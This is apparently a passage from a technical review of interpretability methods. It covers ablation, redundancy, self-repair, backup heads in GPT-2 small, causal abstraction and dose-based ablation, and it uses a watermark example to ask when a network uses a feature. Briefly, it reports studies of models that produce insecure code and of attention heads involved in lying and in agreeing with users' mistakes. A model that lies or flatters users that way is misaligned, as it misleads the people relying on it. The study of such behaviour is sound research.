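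Whole layers of these units showed a similar pattern. Removing the special units from all twelve layers at once increased the error by 5.16 nats, more than the total of about 3.5 nats from removing them one layer at a time, as one would expect if layers can partly replace one another. But removing the same number of random ordinary units from every layer increased the error by 4.63 nats, so most of the 5.16-nat increase is not specific to the special units.

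Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how the chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT represents the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating one unit of a sparse autoencoder rarely changed the behaviour they had already linked to that unit. They suggest that the autoencoder may split one feature into several units, and the model can recover the same information from other words in the text. They therefore chose steering, which works even if the same information remains elsewhere. But the failed ablations alone cannot show that the units were redundant, since ablating an unused unit would also change nothing.

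The same ambiguity affects *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025). Enkhbayar trained models on insecure code labelled "do not use", and the rate at which they produced such code rose from 16.7% to 76.7%. Setting four autoencoder features to zero while the model generated code left the rate at 88%. But when Enkhbayar trained the model further with those features held at zero, the rate fell to 0%. Enkhbayar argues that redundant circuits compensated for the missing features during generation, and that further training removed the behaviour from the weights.

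At least two other explanations are possible:

- **The features may be proxies.** They could be active whenever the model writes insecure code without helping to produce it. Enkhbayar acknowledges this possibility. Amplifying the features had no significant effect either, although a rate of 88% left little room for an increase.
- **The further training may have been enough by itself.** Enkhbayar describes no comparison in which the model gets the same training without the features held at zero. In another condition, training on extra secure code brought the rate down to 10%.

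It is also unclear how well the features match the behaviour, since Enkhbayar ran the behavioural experiments on Llama-3.2-3B but analysed features in Gemma-2-2B.

Researchers can explain away any failed ablation by appealing to redundancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studies attention heads that seem to be involved both in lying and in agreeing with users' mistakes. In Mistral-7B, the heads passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, they passed only the sufficiency test, and ablating them had no more effect than ablating random heads. The paper attributes this to redundant encoding. That explanation may be right, but the same result would occur if the larger models did not normally rely on those heads. The claim of redundancy needs separate evidence, such as a larger set of heads whose joint removal does change the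 behaviour.

These studies suggest that shared and partly redundant carriers are common. None isolates two parts of a large language model that are active together and each sufficient alone, so Mueller's concession still largely holds. A convincing demonstration would remove the first part while holding the second at its normal value, then do the reverse, and then remove both.

### The cost of testing sets

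Finding such parts means testing combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair is feasible for a model of this size. But there are 487,344 sets of three and about 481 million sets of five, and each set may need testing on many inputs. Counting sets of every size, there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

The question of what caused an outcome may also have many correct answers. Halpern considers an election in which 17 people vote for one candidate and 2 for the other. Eight of the 17 would have to switch sides to reverse the result, so under the modified definition any eight of them are a cause of the victory. That gives 24,310 causes, although one sentence can describe them all.

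Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, in which the researcher finds the part with the largest effect, keeps it ablated, and then looks for the next. This works if each part has some effect by itself. In the two-copy network, neither unit has any effect alone, so the search has nothing to guide its first step. The combination of noising and denoising that Chen and colleagues use avoids this problem with little extra work, but does not by itself distinguish simultaneous copies from backups.

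*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses the weights to suggest which sets to test. The method measures how closely the directions one part writes to match those another reads from, then groups strongly connected heads. Building the map for GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics processor. Ablating one group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy earlier text. Such groups are sensible candidates, but two copies that do the same job need not exchange information, so they could end up in different groups.

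*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that divides a model's weights into components and marks the ones that matter for each input. The output should stay the same whichever combination of unmarked components is ablated. Testing every combination would take too many runs, so the method tries some at random and uses gradients to search for others that cause the largest errors.

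This is a demanding test of whether the marked components are enough, but it can still miss a copy. If the method marks only u1 in the two-copy network, ablating u2 never changes the output, so the explanation passes. Searches for the smallest sufficient set can also miss copies, because one copy is always enough. Someone who wants to remove a watermark's influence needs to find all the copies.

### Whether the view is too generous

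A definition that doesn't require an effect to depend on its cause may classify parts that make no difference as causes. Beckers shows that NESS does this because it counts chains of causes. In the network modelled on the hiker, the mark sets u to 1, u sets v to 1, and v = 1 guarantees that y is 1. Under NESS, the mark is therefore a cause of the answer, even though y is 1 for every picture, marked or unmarked.

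Under the NESS definition, a dead unit can count as a cause. Suppose training fixes u1 at 0 in the backup network. On a marked picture, u1 = 0 lets u2 rise to 1, which produces "carton", so u1 = 0 is a NESS cause of the answer. Beckers considers it unacceptable to make the equivalent claim that Suzy's not throwing caused the bottle to shatter.

To remedy this, Beckers requires that some other value of the candidate would not produce the effect along the same chain or part of it. This requirement excludes the dead unit, because u1 = 1 would produce the answer directly, without going through u2. It still includes u1 when the unit works normally, because u1 = 0 could produce the answer only through u2, which is not part of the direct route. It also excludes the mark in the hiker network.

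The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the right result in these cases but fails in a similar one. Halpern imagines a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. As a network, this is

u = S, v = u, y = 1 − v(1 − u),

where u is the antidote and v the poison. Again, y is 1 on every picture. But holding v at its actual value of 1 and setting u to 0 gives y = 0, so u counts as a cause, and so does the mark.

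Halpern answers by considering how normal the imagined situation is. For a network, one could allow only combinations of activations that some picture produces. No picture sets u to 0 and v to 1, so this rule would exclude the mark as a cause. It would still allow both units of the backup network to be 0, as they are on every unmarked picture, so u1 would remain a cause in that network. But in large networks, almost any mixture of frozen and altered activations will be new. Researchers would have to decide how unusual a state may be, and Liu and Chen's experiments suggest that standard distance measures are a poor guide.

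In practice, injection tests can also count too many directions as causes. Danilov and colleagues ran the steering test they used for their autoencoder features on 50 random directions at each of three layers. To pass, a direction had to have a consistent effect on at least 10 of 12 generated texts in at least two of six settings. At the earliest layer, 36 of the 50 random directions passed, compared with 30 at the second and 20 at the third. Most of them had no clearly identifiable kind of effect, and none brought out the model's usual assistant persona, although some of the real features did. The kind of effect an injected activation has is therefore better evidence than the fact that it has one.

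In other cases the definitions may be too strict. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Under both NESS and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, Jane is neither a cause of his death nor part of one, because only Julie's dose was enough to kill him. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane would count. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on what Julie could have done instead, and proposes treating every contribution as a cause.

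The same thing can happen in an ablation experiment. Suppose a network answers "carton" when u1 + u2 is at least 1, with u1 = 0.5 and u2 = 1. If ablation sets units to 0, ablating u2 alone changes the answer, so u1 is not part of a cause. If ablation instead sets u2 to its average, 0.5, and still sets u1 to 0, ablating either unit alone leaves the sum at 1. The answer changes only when both are ablated, so u1 is part of the cause. Whether u1 counts as used therefore depends on the replacement value the experimenter chose for u2.

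## The view that use is a role in the algorithm the network carries out

Knowing that a unit helped cause the answer "carton" does not explain what the unit contributed. On the algorithmic view, a network uses a feature if the feature is a variable in a simpler procedure that the network carries out. For the watermark, the procedure might be to check for the mark, check for the shape, and answer "carton" if either is present. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise by treating both the network and the procedure as causal graphs and defining when the procedure is a faithful simplification of the network.

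### Matching an algorithm to a network

The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that correctly adds three numbers and has three hidden units, L1, L2 and L3. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, stores the third number separately, and then adds the two results. An interchange intervention tests this by copying an intermediate value from one run into another:

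1. Run the algorithm on 1, 3 and 5. The subtotal is 4 and the total is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. The subtotal is 9 and the total is 15.
3. Run it on 1, 3 and 5 again, but replace the subtotal with 9. The total is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by copying L3's activation from the run on 4, 5 and 6 into the run on 1, 3 and 5.

An output of 14 is evidence that L3 carries the subtotal. The fourth step is ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact output, 14, which is not the sum of either input. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, L3 plays the role of the subtotal. If swapping L2 never changes the output, L2 plays no role.

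In general, an alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, together with a function that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. Any other units go into a leftover group that the algorithm ignores. Write τ for the translation, N for the network, A for the algorithm and i for an intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

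τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i that has a translation. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three simplifications: dropping units, merging several units into one variable, and treating several values as one.

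Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing, and interchange accuracy is just how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

### Searching for the carrier

Early studies matched variables with groups of whole units and tried one group after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can fail. The network answers "yes" only if two inputs are both 1. If we call the inputs S and C, its units are

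u1 = 0.94S − 0.34C and u2 = 0.34S + 0.94C,

and it answers "yes" when u1 + u2 is above 1.8. The obvious algorithm has one variable for S and one for C. Start with S = 0 and C = 1, and copy u1 from a run in which both are 1. If u1 carried S, the answer should become "yes". But u1 is now 0.60 and u2 is still 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the answer stays "no".

The algorithm does fit along directions that mix the units. Apart from rounding, 0.94u1 + 0.34u2 equals S, and −0.34u1 + 0.94u2 equals C. Copying only the first of these values raises the sum to 1.88 and changes the answer to "yes".

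Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of directions for each variable. The search rotates the layer's activations into new coordinates, replaces some coordinates with their values from another run, rotates back, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

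Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the search on a network that takes two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer, while alignments with whole units reached at most 0.73. Another algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else in the last step, also solves the task, but its interchange accuracy stayed near 0.5, which is chance.

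A carrier with a perfect score may still track a different feature from the one the search was meant to find. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the search found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second search divided that carrier into parts for the individual words, with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the network that compares pairs scored only about 0.5, so that network seems to represent equality itself.

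### Applying the view to the example networks

The simplest algorithm that uses the mark has one variable, V = S, and answers "carton" when V is 1. The table shows what happens when we try to match V with different units, using pictures in which mark and shape always go together. Interchange accuracy covers these two swaps and the two between pictures of the same kind, where the outputs always match.

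| Network and proposed carrier | Copy from marked to unmarked (prediction: 1) | Copy from unmarked to marked (prediction: 0) | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-route: u1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Two-copy: u1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Two-copy: u1 and u2 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Backup: u1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Backup: u1 and u2 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Disconnected: u1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

As in the noising and denoising tests, u1 alone is sufficient but not necessary in the two-copy and backup networks, so only the pair matches V. The disconnected network in the last row gives the same outputs as the others on all these pictures, and only the swaps show that it does not use u1.

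*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) makes a similar point about 50 small networks that classify handwritten digits. Twenty of them learned from pictures in which the ink matched the size of the digit (below 5, or 5 and above) 50% to 100% of the time. According to the paper, accuracy on new pictures like the training pictures cannot reveal what such a network reads, so the study ran every permitted swap inside the networks.

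The one-variable algorithm fits the single-route, two-copy and backup networks equally well, but a more detailed algorithm can distinguish the last two. In this algorithm, V1 and V2 both equal S, and the answer is "carton" if either is 1. When V1 is matched with u1 and V2 with u2, the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap in the two-copy network. It fails for the backup network, where u2 is 0 even for a marked picture. Copying u2 from a marked picture into an unmarked one therefore leaves the output at 0, but the algorithm predicts 1. The backup network needs a different rule, in which V2 is 1 only if S is 1 and V1 is 0.

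Geiger and colleagues describe an ablation experiment as an algorithm with just three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the experimenter has ablated part of the network. None of these variables represents the feature, so ablation alone can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

On this view, a network has stopped using the watermark when no accurate model of its behaviour needs a variable for the mark. The disconnected network meets this condition even though the mark can be decoded from u1. The rule "answer 'carton' if the shape is right" predicts the network's output on every picture and after every swap of u1, so u1 belongs in the leftover group.

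Researchers must separately decide how accurate the model has to be. If the watermark changes the answer on 2% of pictures, a model that leaves it out is still right on 98%. Geiger and colleagues let researchers choose which interventions to include, how to compare outputs, and whether to report an average or another statistic, such as the largest error. An average over ordinary pictures could hide complete reliance on a rare watermark, so a claim that the network has stopped using the watermark needs a separate result for marked pictures.

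### The objection that an unrestricted map can fit anything

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, provided that:

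- the possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital pictures are;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network's units can accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough function can identify the input from them and compute any variable from it. If every output can be produced by some activation, the reverse function can turn the swapped values into activations that give whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The map itself then carries out the algorithm. For the watermark, this would bring back the weakness of the decodability account, because a network could pass the test just by keeping enough information about its input.

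Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the name task from the patching experiments, using an algorithm with a variable for the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, the algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps' scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

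Geiger and colleagues consider the obvious reply, allowing only linear maps, too restrictive for a general theory because such maps can miss information that a network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and compare the problem to the unresolved dispute over how powerful a probe should be. Even rotations can exploit random structure. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that searching for a rotation could raise interchange accuracy in random networks when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, but not in small random networks.

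Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map had low interchange accuracy on sentences with names absent from its training data. But it did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ in a way that matters. For a watermark, one could search for the carrier using some classes of picture and test it on others.

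*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) keeps some of the network's activations as the variables of a simpler model, replaces other parts of the network, and checks the result with interchange interventions. Because the method doesn't learn a map, the match can't be an artifact of one, but variables that lie along unusual directions may be harder to find.

### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

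*Parasite Features* shows that a linear map can also produce a false match, by reading a feature from one direction and changing the output through another. The disconnected network illustrates this if we add a unit u2 = C and let y = u2. Suppose again that mark and shape always go together, so (u1, u2) is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). Now describe the layer with new coordinates,

z1 = u1 and z2 = u2 − u1.

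This change of variables is linear and reversible, since u2 = z1 + z2. Copying z1 from a marked picture into an unmarked one changes (z1, z2) from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Converting back gives u1 = 1 and u2 = 1, so y rises to 1. Copying z1 in the other direction lowers y to 0. Interchange accuracy is 100%, although z1 depends only on the mark and the network's output depends only on the shape. The error shows up on a marked picture of something other than a carton, where the algorithm predicts 1 but the network outputs 0.

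The paper finds the same effect in language models, with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. One experiment used a made-up grammar rule in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. Pythia 1B does not follow this rule, but the search found a map through which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb the model preferred.

A second experiment tested the more plausible hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B uses a variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The search found a map that made such swaps work, but the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Ablating both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to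 98.8%, while ablating random pairs left it at 99.1%. This is good evidence that Llama does not need these directions for addition, although, as the paper notes, other parts of the model may have compensated.

A theorem in the paper shows that such matches are possible whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A version with stricter conditions covers rotations. The direction that controls the output can be one the network normally uses, unlike the dormant routes Makelov and colleagues described, so checking for unusual activity may not reveal the problem.

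The paper calls a match parasitic if the two directions are causally unrelated, but says it has no exact definition of this for a deep network. A right angle between the directions is a warning sign of a parasitic match. In the search for real subject-verb agreement, the direction that tracked the subject's number lined up with the direction that controlled the verb. For a watermark, the ablation check and pictures that separate the mark from the class would be more direct tests than the angle.

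### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even a sound match between an algorithm and a network may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One computed "either A or B, but not both", the same rule as the unit that responds to either the mark or a white background. A network could compute this in many ways. For example, it could detect that at least one is present and then rule out the case where both are, or it could detect A without B and B without A.

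Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network, which had two hidden layers of three units each. Both aligned perfectly with the network, in a total of 159 different ways. Starting from the network instead of an algorithm, they found 85 circuits, parts of the network that gave all the right answers when everything else was removed. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Across networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment, and larger networks typically had more. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

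These networks are tiny, and nobody can repeat the full count on a large model. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different defensible choices of analysis produce different circuits, which are not functionally interchangeable.

Méloux and colleagues suggest two kinds of response. A pragmatist can accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps control it. Someone who wants a single explanation can demand more, for instance that it account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

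Researchers also usually test only the algorithms they have thought of. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) removes the need to write a full algorithm in advance. The researcher specifies only which answers a variable can produce and which of them a swap should yield. On a standard benchmark, the method performs as well as searches that rely on labelled answers. It makes carriers easier to look for, but the evidence for a carrier is still that a swap produces the intended answer.

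Much of this disagreement does not affect the claim that a network has stopped using a feature. Every correct way of computing "either the mark or a white background, but not both" needs both features, so the rival algorithms differ in how they use the mark, but they all use it. The ambiguity is more serious when a team wants to remove the mark's influence by deleting the part of the network that carries it. In the two-copy and backup networks, a circuit through u1 alone reproduces every output, but after u1 is deleted, the network still gives the same answers through u2.

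## When other parts compensate for the one removed

On a marked picture, ablating u1 in the backup network lowers the output from 1 to 0 if u2 is frozen at 0, so u1's direct effect has a size of 1. If u2 can respond, it rises to 1 and the output stays at 1, so the total effect is 0. Researchers call it self-repair when later parts of a network restore some or all of the output within the same run, without further training.

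The network does not use u1 if we judge use by total effects, but it relies on u1 completely if we judge by direct effects. It is also unclear whether u2 is an unused spare or part of how the network handles the mark. The NESS and Halpern–Pearl definitions both pick u1 as the cause, but they take the network's equations as given. In a language model, researchers first have to find out what the later parts do, and they disagree about it. Some think that ablation makes idle parts active. Others think that the later parts were already counteracting the ablated part, and that ablation only removes this opposition.

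### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied the name task, or indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The paper traced this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and three "name movers" attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Over 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and scored it higher 99.3% of the time.

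Ablating all three name movers reduced the score difference by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects. When Wang and colleagues measured direct effects again with the name movers ablated, they found other heads promoting the right name. They selected the eight strongest and called them backup name movers. In ordinary runs, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

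A circuit without the backups can reproduce the model's answers as long as nobody ablates anything. Wang and colleagues therefore added a requirement they call completeness: the circuit C and the full model M should still behave alike after the same ablations. If F is the average score difference, then

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. A circuit for the two-copy network that contains only u1 fails this test, because removing u1 leaves the circuit with an output of 0 and the network with an output of 1. Their own 26-head circuit passed when they chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time. But a search for the worst cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original score difference.

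They suspected that dropout had caused the backup behaviour. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks that still work without those parts.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair does not require dropout. They found it in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla trained without dropout, and named it the Hydra effect.

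They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. They used direct logit attribution to find the layer's direct effect on the predicted word's score. To find its total effect, they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information.

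When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, later layers responded in two ways. Another attention layer often contributed more; for example, ablating layer 18 increased layer 20's contribution. Some late blocks of units, which normally lower the predicted word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response, and almost all of the response came from the blocks that lower the score.

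McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a small model, y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u:

- **Erasure:** f = −x, so y is always 0.
- **Self-repair:** f is 0 while x equals u, and f is u otherwise, so y equals u whether or not x works normally.

Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged under both erasure and self-repair, which suggests that y does not depend on the input. That is true under erasure but false under self-repair, where y always equals the input. On a marked picture, the self-repair version behaves like the backup network.

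### Copy suppression and other partial explanations

One response has a simple explanation. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of two heads that Wang and colleagues had found to lower the score of the correct name. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. To measure how much of the head's behaviour this copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does and compared the result with fully ablating its direct effect. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

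In the name task, the name movers raise the score of "Mary" and this head lowers it somewhat. Without the name movers there is less to suppress, so the head subtracts less. This head and a similar one in layer 11 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. When the name movers promote a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more, while the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and strengthens the backup heads' copying. McDougall and colleagues also removed only the direction that represents the correct name from the name movers' output. Most backup heads hardly reacted, so they must respond mainly to some other signal.

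These three studies had examined self-repair itself only in narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models on general text. They measured

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect.

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair was partial for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair, and identified two that each account for part of it.

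Normalization is one source of compensation. Before computing its output scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head that agrees with the other parts usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. This can happen without any other part of the network taking over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found that it made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

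The other mechanism works like copy suppression, but in individual units. Suppose one part adds x to a word's score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first part also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x, even though the first part's direct effect was x. In Llama-7B, the most responsive unit in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different units respond on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the words.

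Rushing and Nanda also saw backup name movers copy names in other text when nothing had been ablated. A head can therefore be a backup in one task and do the same job normally elsewhere. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal that the task is done. In support of this, the backup heads began copying names when they were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But the theory does not seem to apply to every kind of head. For instance, heads that look back at the previous word did not appear to have backups.

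### Searching for backups

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by measuring direct effects after an ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper from July 2026, turn this into a general search. The researcher names a set P of parts already known to matter, and every other part u gets the score

score(u) = e(u | P) − e(u).

Here e(u) is the size of the change in the model's output from ablating u alone, and e(u | P) is the size of the further change from ablating u after P has been ablated. Gong and colleagues measure size by squaring the changes in the scores of possible next words and giving more weight to words to which the model assigned higher probability.

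To see why P has to be removed first, suppose the backup network has another unit, u3, that is 0 on every picture, and that y = u1 + u2 + u3. While u1 works, u2 and u3 are both 0, ablating either changes nothing, and a small increase in either would raise the output equally. Activations, gradients and the effects of single ablations are therefore the same for the backup u2 and the irrelevant u3. But once u1 is removed, ablating u2 on a marked picture lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating u3 still has no effect. If size is the squared change, u2 scores 1 − 0 = 1 and u3 scores 0 − 0 = 0.

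Gong and colleagues prove that such indistinguishable pairs can exist. They also prove that the change in u's effect is the sum of all its interactions with one or more of the removed parts. The search therefore takes much less computation than testing every combination, but the researcher has to know P in advance.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small's name task. Ablating the three name movers lowered the right name's margin over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. They then ranked the other 141 heads and scored the ranking against the eight documented backups using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

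| Ranking based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best attribution method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Best measure using only the model without name movers | 0.767 |
| Change between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Same method after removing three other heads | 0.40 |

For the last row, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that disrupted the model about as much as ablating the name movers did. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the high AUC cannot be due to general disruption. Nor is it due to normalization, since holding the normalization fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

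To test whether the heads found this way compensate for the name movers, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their values from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely. They also added the top eight heads to a circuit without backups. This reduced the difference between how the circuit and the model responded to losing the name movers from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the circuit with the documented backups.

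The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The score correlated positively with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. Adding the selected heads to a circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight other models, but better than adding the next most important heads of the same type in only five.

A head can also get a high score without having been dormant. In the two-copy network, ablating u2 alone changes nothing, but ablating it after u1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. u2 therefore gets the same score as the backup, even though u2 is active on every marked picture. The documented backups in GPT-2 small were also active before the ablation, when their combined direct contribution to the right name's margin was 0.57. It rose to 1.68 afterwards.

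### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that later parts of a network always respond to an earlier part's value by the same rule, rather than switching on when the earlier part fails. Ablation, in their view, only changes that value. Comparing a network before and after an ablation cannot settle this, so they vary the strength of the signal in steps.

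They take two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. If a unit has the value a on the first input and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the unit to a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the unit at its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the partner input. At a dose of 0, the unit is halfway between those values and no longer indicates which of the two inputs the network received.

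Suppose a unit has value 3 on one input and 1 on its partner. The midpoint is 2 and the contrast is −2. Setting the unit to zero gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which is past the full swap at −1. On the partner input, the contrast is +2, so zeroing the unit gives a dose of +2, which doubles the original signal. If the two values were 2.1 and 1.9, zeroing the unit on the first input would give a dose of −20.

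Mean ablation has a similar problem. If the unit's average over the whole data set is 2.5, replacing its value with this average gives a dose of 0.5 on the first input of the first pair and 5 on the first input of the second pair. Researchers who think they are removing a signal may therefore be reversing or amplifying it, by an amount that varies between inputs.

Ahmad and colleagues then measure what a later unit contributes at each dose. They replace its value with its value on the partner input and record how much the right answer's margin falls. Their proposed law for this contribution is

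E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution at dose 0 and γ is the strength of the response to the earlier unit. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the earlier signal weakens. A unit with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

If a part switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. The table compares such a switch with a counterweight for which own = 1 and γ = −1.

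| Dose given to the earlier unit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a counterweight | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Contribution of a switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both go from 0 to 2 between the normal run and a full swap, so they can be told apart only by their results at the doses in between.

In the main experiment, four chat models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied these units and measured 81 later units and directions whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 68 with slopes reliably different from zero, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 across the models, where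 1 would be perfect. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

The weights alone partly predicted the size of the slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the claim that the response is built into the network before any ablation.

The evidence for a straight line is less conclusive than the count of 68 suggests. A switch would also have a nonzero slope, so only the predictions at intermediate doses test the shape, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit. The contributions are also averages over hundreds of statements, so they could look like a line even if a unit switched on at a different dose for each statement. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, where many zero ablations fall, and the law no longer holds there.

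The main experiment also covers only one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units with readable vocabulary, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ for other tasks and units. They found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But they swapped the values of one or two units, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a whole head often does.

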